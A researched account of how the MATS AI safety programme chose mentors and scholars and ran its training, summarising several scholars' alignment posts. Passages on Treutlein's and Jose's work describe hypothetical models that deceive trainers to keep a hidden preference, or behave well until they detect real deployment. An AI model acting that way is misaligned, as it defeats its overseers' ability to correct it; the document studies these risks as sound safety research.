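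### A committee to choose the mentors

To make his choices less arbitrary, Kidd turned to people he considered better judges. On Into AI Safety, he described listing experts, asking them which researchers the programme should work with, inviting those researchers and others to apply, and having the experts assess the applications. He made this sound like an immediate response to the summer of 2022. But the retrospective on winter 2023–24 listed an advisory board for mentor selection among changes still to come, so any earlier consultation was probably informal.

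*MATS mentor selection* (Filan and Kidd, 2025) describes how the programme chose mentors for winter 2024–25. By then, 87 people wanted to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, but the programme had room for only about 80 scholars. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 agreed. Each adviser rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in fields the adviser knew, suggested how many scholars each applicant should have, and declared any conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four reviews.

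As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more, and some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It accepted 61% of applicants in oversight and control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are untrustworthy) and 29% of those in interpretability, so the earlier plan to reduce interpretability's dominance had some effect.

Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, the field closest to the theory that the programme began with. MATS gave special attention to specialists' ratings when it chose mentors for neglected areas, but this gives one person a great deal of influence when a field has only one specialist among the advisers.

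One reader complained that statistics about the advisers' fields did not let outsiders judge the process, and asked for names. MATS replied that it had promised the advisers anonymity so that they could be frank, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous peer review was a recent invention with a poor record. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers; the other two asked not to be listed. The ten included Nanda, who had mentored in winter 2022–23, and Marius Hobbhahn, who had been one of Hubinger's scholars in the same cohort. The committee drew on more people's judgement than Kidd's reading list had, but some of its members had been through the programme themselves.

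For a more recent summer, Kidd said, 275 people applied to be mentors and about 30 advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. For the rest, it considered returning mentors' past ratings, and new mentors' applications and which agendas the programme still lacked. It turned down about 80% of applicants overall.

Kidd still calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, although he says that at least 100 of the mentors he turns away are good enough. He passes their names to other programmes. Mentors may well be scarce across the field, but MATS now seems to be limited more by places for scholars. In April 2022 the organisers had assumed that it would be limited more by mentors.

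### Do the mentors reflect the funders' tastes?

Kidd gave another reason for the committee in the same interview. From early on, he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) decided what to fund, so that MATS could copy its method and improve on it. He did this by recruiting the kind of experts the funder consulted. Coefficient Giving liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

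The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, called this a red flag, or at least an orange one, because it sounded as though MATS chose its mentors according to what would bring in money. Kidd denied this, saying that for at least two and a half years the funder had trusted MATS's process and MATS had not consulted it about individual mentors. He compared MATS to a regranter, an organisation that decides for itself where to send a donor's money. He thought other funders were choosier about the research they would support, because they were looking for gaps that Coefficient Giving had left and found few.

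This answers the charge that a funder picks the mentors, but Haimes's worry also covers indirect influence. If MATS consults the same experts as its largest funder does, it will tend to reach the same conclusions without anyone applying pressure, and researchers whom those experts underrate will lose out with both. The places MATS reserves for variety reduce the problem, provided its staff are willing to back people the committee rated lower.

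MATS had less protection from funders' influence during its early cohorts. Kidd said that at the time there was "a lot more discussion and back and forth" with grant managers about the kinds of research they wanted to support. MATS was unknown and needed their money, and it had no formal committee whose judgement it could cite when it disagreed with them.

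## Selecting scholars

In the pilot, SERI paid participants to write for six weeks before Hubinger decided whom to keep. This test was too expensive to use once applications were open and there were several mentors, so in 2022 the organisers asked each mentor to write questions for applicants to answer in their own time.

### The procedure in 2022

In April, Kidd and colleagues described their ideal applicant as someone who knew the alignment field as well as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals, had done technical research in a subject such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience, and strongly wanted a career in alignment. For the winter cohort, they added that the research experience would ideally be at postgraduate level and the motivation "particularly on longtermist grounds", meaning concern for the very long-run future. They encouraged people who fell short of this to apply anyway,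 because several earlier scholars had got in without expecting to.

The organisers wanted each mentor's questions alone to be enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. In the winter, they sent a CV and a set of answers to each stream they wanted to join. The organisers assessed each application independently, based on the answers and the applicant's research experience, so a weak answer for one stream did not count against an applicant in another. They warned that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

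Winter applications opened on 24 September 2022 and closed on 24 October. The organisers planned to announce decisions on 2 November, which gave them and the mentors nine days to read the applications. They had allowed less time in the summer, when they extended the deadline from 15 to 22 May but still aimed to decide by 27 May. One applicant who was still waiting after that date asked about progress in a comment, then added that an acceptance letter had just arrived.

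Winter applicants could also propose their own agenda, but probably few got in that way, because the organisers said in 2023 that they had generally not accepted scholars without a mentor.

### What the mentors asked

One scholar from the summer cohort published their successful answers, with only minor corrections, as *My SERI MATS application*. Alex Gray first asked applicants to pick a risk that very large language models might pose in future. They then had to explain why it could matter, how to demonstrate the failure in a model as weak as GPT-2, how to measure progress on it, and what data they would generate with $10,000.

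The applicant imagined that researchers could translate a model's internal states into plain language and use a second model to look for harmful thoughts. The applicant worried that the first model might phrase a harmful thought in a way the second did not recognise, and so proposed measuring how well current models paraphrase and paying people $15 an hour to collect different ways of saying the same thing. Gray's questions lead an applicant from a distant worry towards work that someone could start next month, and they expose any weak step in the reasoning. Here the weak step was the connection between paraphrasing and hidden harmful thoughts. The applicant admitted that a better score would only show whether the risk was important, without removing it.

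Leo Gao asked about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe. In one question, he asked about the implications of a claim in his own post on the subject.

A third set of questions, probably Stuart Armstrong's, gave applicants several image classifiers that could tell huskies from lions. Applicants had to define and train a new classifier that did the same job using different features. For example, if the existing classifiers relied on the snow behind the huskies, the new one might use the animal's shape. The hard part is defining "different features" precisely without a list of features.

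In the winter, Dan Hendrycks set a reading task. For this, Kay, in *SERI MATS*, summarised two posts from *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series Hendrycks had co-written. Hendrycks offered extra credit for disagreement, and Kay objected that the first post gave little evidence beyond one expert's opinion for its claim that safety culture was the most important indirect influence on safety. The second task was to criticise a prominent piece of alignment theory in 250 to 500 words. Kay chose *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper by Hubinger and colleagues on inner optimisers, and complained that it contained no experiments and did not discuss language models.

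Vivek Hebbar's problems, which also served for applicants to Nate Soares, were the most demanding of those that survive. Hebbar called them research questions and expected good answers to be valuable in their own right. MIRI offered prizes, probably of around $5,000, for excellent ones. Applicants had to attempt at least one of the first two problems:

- Choose a proposal for aligning AI and a specific task, such as guarding a diamond vault, and describe the training process in concrete detail. Then take two or three arguments from a well-known list of reasons to expect disaster, decide whether they apply to the proposal, and suggest a way round one of them.
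- Design an AI that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible, using a computer with unlimited speed and memory.
- Summarise an alignment idea in at most 100 words, and in another 100 explain what would have to be true of the world for it to work.
- Analyse one point in that list of reasons, or in a published reply to it.

The third problem resembles the pilot's distillations, and Hebbar said its main purpose was to find people who could explain technical work well.

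### What a good answer to the diamond problem would reveal

Researchers at MIRI devised the diamond problem long before Hebbar used it. The problem sets aside two common reasons for failing to align an AI, limited computing power and the difficulty of saying what people value. An applicant still has to explain how to make a system pursue even a simple goal.

In a first attempt, the computer might search through all possible programs for those that reproduce everything its sensors have recorded, and treat them as models of the world. For each action it could take, it would run the models forward and count the diamond. It would then take the action with the highest count.

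The first difficulty is counting the diamonds. An applicant could define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but the computer's best model of the world may be written in terms of quantum fields, without identifying which patterns are carbon atoms. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, lists this problem as "ontology identification". The applicant could instead train the system to recognise diamonds in camera images, but then it might count convincing fakes as diamonds.

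Another difficulty is that this scheme treats the computer as if it were outside the world. A planner that does not know it runs on a physical machine might drop an anvil on that machine without expecting its calculations to stop. The same entry mentions this "anvil problem" and the need for the system to keep its goal when it modifies itself or builds other AI systems. If other agents can predict what the system will do, it must also take their predictions into account when it decides.

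Hebbar did not expect a solution. He told applicants to write down every difficulty they noticed and submit even failed ideas. He preferred detailed pseudocode because a verbal description can hide the hardest step, as "count the diamond" does here. The problem therefore tests whether someone can make a vague plan precise and then keep looking for faults in it. Six days before the deadline, the instructions were changed to require anyone whose solution used deep learning to specify the setup and explain why the system would behave as claimed in new situations.

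One applicant proposed simulating every possible AI design, measuring how much diamond each would produce, and building the best one. This is clever because it judges designs by their results, without having to give an AI the right goal directly. But the simulation still needs some way to recognise diamond. A search through every possible design would also tend to find one that succeeds only because of a mistake in the simulated physics.

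The mentors disagreed about what a good solution would look like. That autumn Turner proposed training an AI around diamonds and shaping its rewards so that it came to care about them. Soares doubted that this would work because he expected the AI to learn rough substitutes for the goal and eventually fill the universe with something other than diamond. Both men were choosing scholars for the same cohort, so they might well have judged the same answer differently.

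### Is it better to reject a strong applicant than to admit a weak one?

In April 2022, Kidd and colleagues wrote that they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". With a stricter threshold, a programme admits fewer weak participants but also rejects more strong ones.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 people apply and 20 are suited to the work. Each person admitted gets an hour and a half of a mentor's time a week for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total.

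| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants admitted | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Unsuited applicants admitted | 36 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Total admitted | 54 | 21 |
| Mentor hours spent on unsuited scholars | 432 | 108 |
| Suited applicants lost | 2 | 8 |

The strict threshold avoids 324 wasted hours but rejects six more suited people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time the mentors have. If they have only 252 hours, they can take 21 scholars. The strict threshold fills those places with 12 suited people and nine unsuited ones. The lenient threshold leaves 54 candidates for the same places, and a random choice among them would include only about seven suited people.

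If the mentors have plenty of time, the lenient threshold looks better. It brings in six additional suited people for 396 more hours of mentoring, or 66 hours per additional suited person. That is little time compared with the decades of useful work a researcher may do.

The organisers later gave a second reason for strictness. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) argued in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that a few exceptional scholars would account for most of the programme's impact, so selection had to distinguish well among the strongest applicants. This supports using a more accurate test. In the example, a test that admitted 16 suited people and still only nine unsuited ones would take just 48 more mentor hours than the strict threshold, all spent on suited people. But it is a poor reason to prefer rejecting strong applicants, since one of those rejected might have been exceptional.

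The rule therefore depends on mentors' time being scarce. It was, but not equally for every mentor. In summer 2023 one mentor found no application good enough and took nobody. On the other hand, a weak scholar also needs money, housing and a desk, and a mentor who is unhappy with their scholars might leave. The organisers of the summer 2022 cohort could still turn people away after the research sprint, which gave them some protection against mistaken admissions.

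### What the method cost applicants

The questions saved mentors time by requiring unpaid work from applicants. Hebbar's first problem required roughly 700 to 1,150 words on top of a detailed description of a training process, and he estimated that his third involved 10 to 100 pages of reading. Some applicants were much quicker. One scholar wrote the answers in *My SERI MATS application* in a single pass close to the deadline, and later called one of the claims "a stretch".

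Applying could also be useful in itself. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how an applicant to a later cohort learned about several research areas and what mentors look for, then chose a different opportunity.

When a programme rejects most applicants, the time they spend applying adds up, even if each spends only a little. In summer 2023 the programme turned down 392 applicants. If each spent ten hours applying, they did 3,920 hours of unpaid work in total. Mentors would have spent 720 hours with the 60 scholars who reached the research phase, assuming 12 hours per scholar.

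The questions also favoured people who already followed the debates on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. An applicant who had never read Gao's post or the list of reasons to expect disaster had to catch up before answering. Recruitment favoured the same people. In its reply on movement building, MATS said that it advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on two specialist job boards and on the two forums, and that scholars generally came from AI safety and effective altruism circles. A good physicist outside those circles might never have heard of the programme.

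When mentors write and judge their own questions, applicants also have a reason to tell them what they want to hear. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts argue that complex systems often fail in ways that people discover through experiments, and they criticise research that reasons about a hypothetical superintelligence. Kay then faulted Hubinger's paper for lacking experiments and suggested that studying complex systems could have led to the same insight. Kay may well have believed this, and also disagreed with Hendrycks on other points, but an applicant who wanted to please Hendrycks could have written much the same critique.

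Some applicants were willing to disagree. In *My SERI MATS application*, one applicant responded to a question from Gao by guessing which argument Gao expected, then gave a different one and asked to be told if it was wrong. The programme accepted this applicant, so it did not require complete agreement.

### Why the organisers accepted these costs

Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that the hard questions would put off some promising people, but thought this was worth it because the answers made their judgements of applicants less noisy. A CV shows where someone has studied but little about how they approach an unsolved problem, and few people had a record in alignment research that mentors could examine.

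The difficulty was also meant to deter people who only wanted a job in AI and could find an easier route to one. Critics worried that programmes like this would train people who went on to make AI more powerful rather than safer. MATS replied that it deliberately made itself less attractive than comparable programmes in the AI industry. It paid much less than a typical scholar could earn from an industry internship, expected prior knowledge of AI safety, and required "earnest engagement with complex AI safety questions".

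This probably discouraged people with little interest in safety, but it also discouraged people who cared about safety and had a full-time job, a family or no friends in the field to ask for advice. An essay is also a fairly unreliable test of motives, because a capable applicant can learn to write convincingly about a danger without worrying about it.

For summer 2023, the organisers advertised more widely, on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. They expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result, but kept the barriers to entry.

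### How many people applied?

The organisers did not publish application totals for either 2022 cohort at the time. They have since given an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022, which implies about 94 applicants if it refers only to the 31 scholars, and more if it also includes people who started the online training but did not go to Berkeley. There seems to be no figure for winter 2022–23.

Summer 2023 is the nearest cohort with full figures. That summer, 461 people applied and the programme accepted 69 of them, or 15%, for online training. Rocket and colleagues reported that the rate varied from 0% to 31% between mentors. An applicant's chances depended heavily on which mentor they chose, although the rates alone do not show whether some mentors had higher standards or attracted more applicants.

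The first open cohort was much easier to get into than later ones. Its acceptance rate was about twice that of summer 2023 and nearly six times that of summer 2026, which may explain why some early scholars got in when they had not expected to.

### Selection in 2026

Completed applications reached 1,184 for the summer 2024 cohort, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). They fell to 878 for the next cohort but had risen to about 2,200 by summer 2026. Mentors could not read long essays from that many people, so in 2026 MATS moved to a central review.

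The new process had three stages. In the first, applicants described their experience and motivation and chose broad research tracks, and a language model removed those clearly below the minimum standard. In the second, language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria. In the third, the highest-scoring applicants applied to individual streams, which set tests or held interviews and ranked their preferred candidates. Neel Nanda ran a separate process for his own stream.

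MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records 2,203 applicants after duplicates were removed. Of these, 1,991 passed the first screen, but only 804 reached the streams. A total of 189 were ranked by at least one stream, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

For people applying to do experimental work, the score was

S = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15P,

where R is research skill, T is technical ability and P is soft skills. Machine learning engineering made up half of T, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics counted directly for only 7% of the total. MATS also reduced R by 15% if an applicant's research experience was in an adjacent field, and by 40% if it was in a distant one.

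In 2022, someone with an unusual background could get in by impressing one mentor with one essay, whereas in 2026 a mathematician applying to do experiments could lose a large part of their score before the application reached any stream. But central review is fairer in other respects, because everyone on a track is judged by the same criteria and applicants no longer need to write several long essays at the outset.

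MATS still asks something like the old questions in an optional test of "research taste", in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) covers 393 people who took the test. Streams ranked 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom grade. MATS flagged another 24 people for misusing AI tools. Their average score was almost the same as the top group's, but streams ranked only three of them. Unsupervised essays like those of 2022 would now be much harder to trust.

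### Can an application predict who will do well?

The central score predicts fairly well whom the streams will want. The AUC is the probability that a random applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a random applicant whom no stream ranked. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.82 across all applicants for experimental work. Much of that is automatic, because people with low scores rarely reached a stream that could rank them. Among those who did reach the streams, the AUC was 0.68.

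Predicting how well people do after they arrive is much harder. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings of scholars in three cohorts. Information from the applications accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in the first cohort, 34% in the second and 26% in the third. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. Each figure is based on only 55 to 67 people, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

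In an overview of selection since 2024, MATS (2026) found that applicants who scored well on a timed programming test were more likely to get in, but that scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The overview recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only applicants who had been admitted. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it may predict little about which professional players are best, since nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a programming test might help reject weak applicants even if it cannot rank strong ones. Applicants admitted despite low scores probably also had other strengths that impressed the selectors. To find out how much the test predicts, MATS would have to admit some people without looking at their scores.

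The ratings are also an imperfect measure. Mentors scored domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission separately, but scholars who scored well on one usually scored well on all. MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a scholar affects every rating.

Some people who know the early cohorts think the programme now selects for the wrong qualities. One critic, who hires for Lightcone, argued that the typical participant had become weaker and that half of a recent cohort could barely explain why AI might be an existential risk. The organisers disputed this and said that scholars' technical ability had improved. They agreed that many mentors now care more about carrying out research than about knowledge of AI safety strategy, but considered this an advantage. By contrast, answering the first of Hebbar's problems required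 a detailed explanation of how an AI system might go wrong.

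## Online training and the two-week research sprint

Scholars in both 2022 cohorts spent several weeks learning online before anyone travelled to Berkeley. For the summer cohort, Kidd and colleagues planned four weeks of reading and group discussion, from 6 June to 1 July, at about 10 hours a week. Each participant would then spend two weeks, from 4 to 15 July, on a "research sprint" with a mentor to test whether they worked well together. If all went well, the participant would start in Berkeley on 25 July.

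This plan adds up to six weeks online, but MATS now gives the length as five. Scholars published a burst of posts in mid-July, when the sprint was due to end. If the organisers did drop a week, it was probably a week of reading.

For the winter, Kidd and colleagues planned six weeks of training at 10 to 20 hours a week, starting on 7 November. That was 60 to 120 hours in total, compared with 40 hours of reading and discussion in the summer. They gave the end date as 14 December in one place and 16 December in another, and only the later date makes six full weeks. They promised an advanced alignment curriculum, a reading list from each mentor, and workshops on rationality and on building models of a problem.

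It is unclear whether the winter cohort had a sprint before Berkeley. The call for applications mentioned a remote one, but the timetable left no time for it. One scholar labelled a post "SERI MATS Research Sprint" in February 2023, but the cohort was already in Berkeley by then.

### Wentworth's exercises

John Wentworth used the summer to test his ideas about how to produce strong researchers. He explained in *MATS Models* (2022) that he put his scholars into teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the others express their ideas and wrote up the results. Few people are good at all three jobs. He wanted theorists and experimentalists to work together because experiments help to rule out false theories, and experimenters can use a theory to decide where to look. He thought that in larger groups someone usually ends up watching the others work.

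The distillitator had to draw out a theorist's half-formed idea without adding to it, because a vague intuition is easily lost when someone else suggests a clearer one. Scholars practised this in several of Wentworth's exercises. In one, a scholar read the summary of an unfamiliar paper and gave a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complained that the example was too vague, which Wentworth found almost nobody did enough.

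Another exercise was to turn an intuition into mathematics. For example, if you want ten people to come to a party, you have to send them all the same time and place. The general claim is that anything that steers the world towards a narrow outcome must take actions that are consistent with one another. The scholar then had to say what kind of mathematical object each part of the claim was, and check that whatever could vary in the party example could also vary in the formula.

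Wentworth ran a longer version in the winter. RohanS (2022), in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, described it day by day. Participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour, and most weeks had a theme:

| Week | Theme | One of the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Work out from measurements where a ball rolling off a ramp will land, and catch it in a cup, ideally first time |
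| 2 | Experiment | Train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then study how its outputs depend on its weights |
| 3 | Writing | Learn a piece of mathematics slightly beyond your grasp and explain it |
| 4 | Theory | Define the boundary of an agent mathematically |
| 5 | Strategy | List alignment proposals, their flaws and possible repairs, and look for flaws that keep recurring |
| 6 | Plans | Present a plan and get Wentworth's opinion of it |

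The experiment week drew on Hebbar's work on flat basins, which probably came out of the pilot and had become teaching material within a year. Participants struggled most with this week. RohanS did not get very far with the main experiment, and another participant commented that the group had trouble finishing the same exercises. Wentworth replied that he had recorded some relevant linear algebra lectures too late for this cohort, and that many exercises had needed more time.

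He thought he had seriously mishandled only the conjecture workshop. A conjecture needs some properties that you assume and others that you derive from them. Many participants formally defined an intuitive concept without claiming that anything followed from the definition.

RohanS enjoyed the training and planned to repeat several exercises, but this is weak evidence that it made anyone a better researcher. Wentworth said in the summer that he did not know whether the workshops taught lasting skills. His only evidence was that people reported getting a lot out of doing each one once.

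### Hubinger's training stories

Hubinger's scholars mainly read and wrote about proposals for safe AI. *MATS Program*, a list of the programme's posts on LessWrong, includes nine by scholars between 15 and 19 July 2022, five of them on 18 July. Most of these posts probably came from his stream. Their subjects suggest what the scholars had been reading about: how to get a model to report what it knows, how interpretability could be useful, whether the first powerful AI systems would resemble one another, and Hubinger's idea of a training story.

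Hubinger had introduced training stories in a post called *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* A training story has two parts. The training goal describes the algorithm that developers hope the system will learn and why a system running it would be safe and useful. The training rationale explains why training would produce that algorithm rather than another.

If a network is being trained to recognise cats, the goal might be for it to use the same visual cues as people. This would be safe because using those cues doesn't involve planning or pursuing an aim. The rationale starts with constraints that any successful network must meet, such as classifying the training pictures correctly. But a network that pursued cat classification as an aim, and would take drastic action to achieve it, could meet them too. The rationale therefore also needs what Hubinger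 called nudges, which are reasons to expect training to favour the harmless network, perhaps because it is simpler.

*Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces one of Hubinger's examples, in which developers want a system that only makes predictions. They rely on training's bias towards simple solutions to produce one, and use interpretability tools mainly to check that this is working. If they find signs that the system is pursuing goals, they stop training.

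The framework is useful because it makes people say which algorithm they want and why they expect to get it, which lets others test part of the story. For instance, the texture bias that McDougall had discussed in his distillation counts against the story about cats. The framework is also demanding, since every system that fits the goal description has to be safe.

### Treutlein's training goal

In *Training goals for large language models*, Johannes Treutlein (2022) applied the first half of the framework. He wanted a more capable version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, that would only predict text. Researchers would train it further on alignment papers and posts, ask it to criticise or extend drafts, and then train it on the resulting research. He hoped it would be "myopic", optimising only for its next prediction and not for influence on the world.

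Myopia might help if, for example, a model has developed a liking for the word "banana". A model that cares about the future may avoid the word during training so that nobody corrects the preference, and use it freely later. A myopic model writes "banana" at once, and training removes the habit. But Treutlein saw that if a myopic model could already plan, it might start deceiving its trainers as soon as it realised that it would have later chances to write the word.

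He was also concerned about self-fulfilling predictions. If many people trust a model that forecasts a market crash, they will sell and cause one. If f(p) is the outcome when the model predicts p, a self-fulfilling prediction is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. There may be several fixed points, and a model optimised for accuracy over time has an incentive to choose the one that makes the world easiest to predict, however bad it is for people.

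Treutlein borrowed a solution from Stuart Armstrong, another of that summer's mentors. With a small probability ε, people ignore the prediction and score it against what happens. Otherwise they use the prediction but never score it. The model's expected score is then ε times its accuracy in a world where nobody acted on the prediction, so influencing people does not raise its score. Training on existing text has a similar effect because predictions cannot change that text, but rewarding the model for answers that people like does not.

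The problem returns if some of the training text comes from copies of the model. Suppose a model predicts a number n and its trainers then teach it to predict n + 1. Its predictions will keep rising forever. If the trainers keep only the last digit, the predictions will cycle through the ten digits. A more sophisticated model might account for its copies reasoning the same way, and choose a prediction that suits all of them. Treutlein suggested arranging models in order and training each only on text from earlier ones, with the first trained only on human writing. Every chain of models simulating other models would then end.

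He deliberately left out the training rationale, though he acknowledged that the proposal was useful only if someone could train such a model. This was a reasonable way to divide up a hard problem. The post explained what developers should hope for and how that could go wrong, but without a training rationale it could not show that the approach was safe.

Treutlein had discussed asking such a model for an alignment textbook written 100 years from now, a more ambitious use that he considered less safe. One reader objected that people already write texts that pretend to come from the future, so a model that predicts the most likely text would imitate those without solving alignment. Treutlein agreed that a prompt alone would probably not work.

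Another reader, probably the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn, asked whether the model could simulate a world in which nobody used such models, which would avoid the problem with copies. Treutlein thought this would be difficult because any recent research worth giving the model would contain text that earlier models had helped write. The reader also doubted that putting the models in order would be enough, since even the first step would involve a model simulating itself.

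### Jose's simulated researcher

Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), published the same day, started from a similar picture but covered in more detail whether training would produce the right kind of model. Jose argued that a predictor searches for likely worlds rather than optimal ones, so if asked for a lot of paperclips, it would describe someone buying them from a shop. He hoped researchers could use a very capable predictor to simulate a superhuman alignment researcher.

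However, the simulated researcher might not be honest. If it suspected that it was in a simulation, it could behave well until it saw a sign that people in the real world were about to act on its advice. Jose's example was the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem. Researchers could fake this sign in a prompt, but they could not anticipate every sign.

He then considered how to stop training from producing a system with goals of its own. Developers might start each large model from the weights of a smaller one that they believed to be harmless, although the larger model might need to work differently. They might also check throughout training that the model was myopic, but he shared Treutlein's worry that it could become deceptive as soon as it stopped being myopic. Checking for any sign of agency would be a stronger test, and Jose thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody knew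 how to train a model not to have it.

In the most probing comment, a reader distinguished prompting a model from changing what it believes. A prompt that describes its author as brilliant and trustworthy is only more text, which the model need not treat as true. The reader also asked whether two similar prompts would give similar advice. Jose replied that he had meant prompting, and that in his limited experience with GPT-3, larger models were less sensitive to exact wording.

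Someone else questioned Jose's claim that training a model to predict several steps ahead would "realistically" give it goals of its own, since the evidence was mostly theoretical. Jose said he now held that view less strongly. He had proposed experiments that could help, such as comparing how models of different sizes handle self-fulfilling predictions, but the post reported only preliminary attempts with GPT-3.

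### What could a sprint reveal?

Hubinger could learn more from posts like these than from an application essay. As in the pilot, he saw how scholars used his advice, but now he also saw whether they could find the weak points in their own proposals. The scholars learned whether they stayed interested in his questions, which could matter as much as ability. RohanS, for example, finished Wentworth's winter training preferring theory and writing to experiments.

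Two weeks were too short to show whether someone could come up with a new research direction, and Hubinger was partly judging work that had begun elsewhere. Treutlein credited the main idea behind his training goal to the researchers Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Jose took his strategy from a researcher known as Janus, who had already mentored him at AI Safety Camp, another programme for newcomers.

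The dates also made it awkward to reject people. Scholars were due to start in Berkeley only ten days after the sprint ended, and those from abroad needed permission to enter the United States. The organisers had planned to use B-1 visas that summer, but later warned that these could take much longer to arrive than the three-day alternative open to some nationalities. Some scholars would have had to apply before they knew whether they had a place.

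Treutlein was among those who went on to Berkeley. He and Rubi Hudson, who had published two of the July posts, later wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) with Hubinger, Jermyn and a fifth author. Jermyn had already listed Treutlein's post as background reading in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a follow-up to his own earlier work.

MATS does not seem to have said how many people took part in the sprint without going on to Berkeley. If the drop-out rate was the same as in summer 2023, about 36 people would have started, of whom 31 went on. This estimate is rough because the later cohort's training was different and some people may have left by choice.

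The general training soon became much shorter, lasting two weeks by winter 2023–24, according to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, although Neel Nanda's applicants followed a separate schedule. Nanda had mentored nine people at once through the programme, as he discussed in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He does not seem to have published his training plan for winter 2022–23, but he later made a long online trial central to how he selected applicants.

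*Neel Nanda MATS Applications* describes the 2025 version, in which applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task. About 32 of them then joined a paid five-week online trial, and about eight of those got places in Berkeley. This trial was a much stricter test than the summer 2022 sprint appears to have been. It can also help people without a record in the field. Nanda reported in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that five of his eight scholars in one recent cohort had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability.

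## The Berkeley phase: daily work, support and costs

The summer cohort was in Berkeley from 25 July to 16 September 2022, and the winter cohort was there from 3 January to 24 February 2023. Kidd and colleagues expected winter scholars to work 40 hours a week. They would consider 20 hours for a very promising person with other commitments, but still wanted part-time scholars to attend most of the events. They would also consider an online place for an exceptional person.

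### How scholars lived and worked

Scholars spent most of the week on their research project, including an hour or two with their mentor. The organisers planned two or three seminars or workshops a week over the eight weeks and invited speakers with opposing views about alignment.

Winter scholars also organised their own activities. MATS mentions weekly lightning talks of a few minutes each, workshops on research tools and technical writing, and study groups on mechanistic interpretability and linear algebra. Studying linear algebra made sense because Wentworth had recorded his lectures on it too late for the online training. The organisers ran workshops on research strategy, including how to break a problem into parts.

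In summer 2022 the programme paid for scholars' housing, offices and social events with Bay Area researchers. Kidd and colleagues thought sharing housing and offices could be "extremely beneficial for the development of new ideas". They said they had already seen promising collaboration in the pilot's office and housing, but gave no examples.

Lightcone gave the programme a lot of help with office space. It had opened its Berkeley office in August 2021, and around 500 to 600 people used it over the next year and a half. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) puts the monthly cost at about $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, not counting Lightcone's own staff. For one early MATS cohort, Lightcone's staff furnished an extra floor, hired another person to help run the office and later closed the floor, without charging MATS for their work. For a later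 cohort, MATS paid well over $100,000 to use two and a half of Lightcone's buildings for two months. The early cohorts therefore cost more to host than their grants suggest.

On 26 January 2023, about halfway through the winter cohort's eight-week stay, Lightcone told people that the office would close on 24 March. Ben Pace, who ran it with Oliver Habryka, thought this left enough time to avoid disrupting any MATS mentorships. The stay would be over by then, but anyone who remained in Berkeley for an extension would need somewhere else to work.

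### What scholars gained from being there

On the Into AI Safety podcast, Kidd argued that people who work in shared offices learn things that nobody publishes. He said that some researchers will not put their honest views about AI safety in writing because they would look bad, and that people form relationships in person that they would not form by reading each other's posts. He compared the Bay Area for AI safety researchers to Los Angeles for actors.

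Kidd also argued that he could meet at most 300 people at an online careers fair with 300 newcomers, but if the same 300 came to the Bay Area, each of them could meet a thousand others. The number of possible pairs within a cohort also rises quickly with its size, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 31 summer scholars could form 465 pairs and the 58 winter scholars could form 1,653, about three and a half times as many.

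However, most possible pairs of people never work together. Pace saw few new collaborations begin in the Lightcone office, except between people who had known each other for a long time. He thought people there had invested little in one another. The exceptions he named included Wentworth's exercises and the shard theory teams, both of which had a MATS mentor at the centre. This suggests that working on a shared project encourages collaboration more than sharing a building does.

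Jesse Hoogland, a scholar in Hubinger's winter stream, calls the in-person programme "the most impactful and high-energy two months I've ever been a part of" in MATS's profile of him, *Jesse Hoogland*. In a testimonial published by Kidd and colleagues, Thomas Larsen, who attended both cohorts, said he had learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have on his own. Otherwise, he said, he would have studied a branch of mathematics he enjoyed without knowing which parts of the problem mattered.

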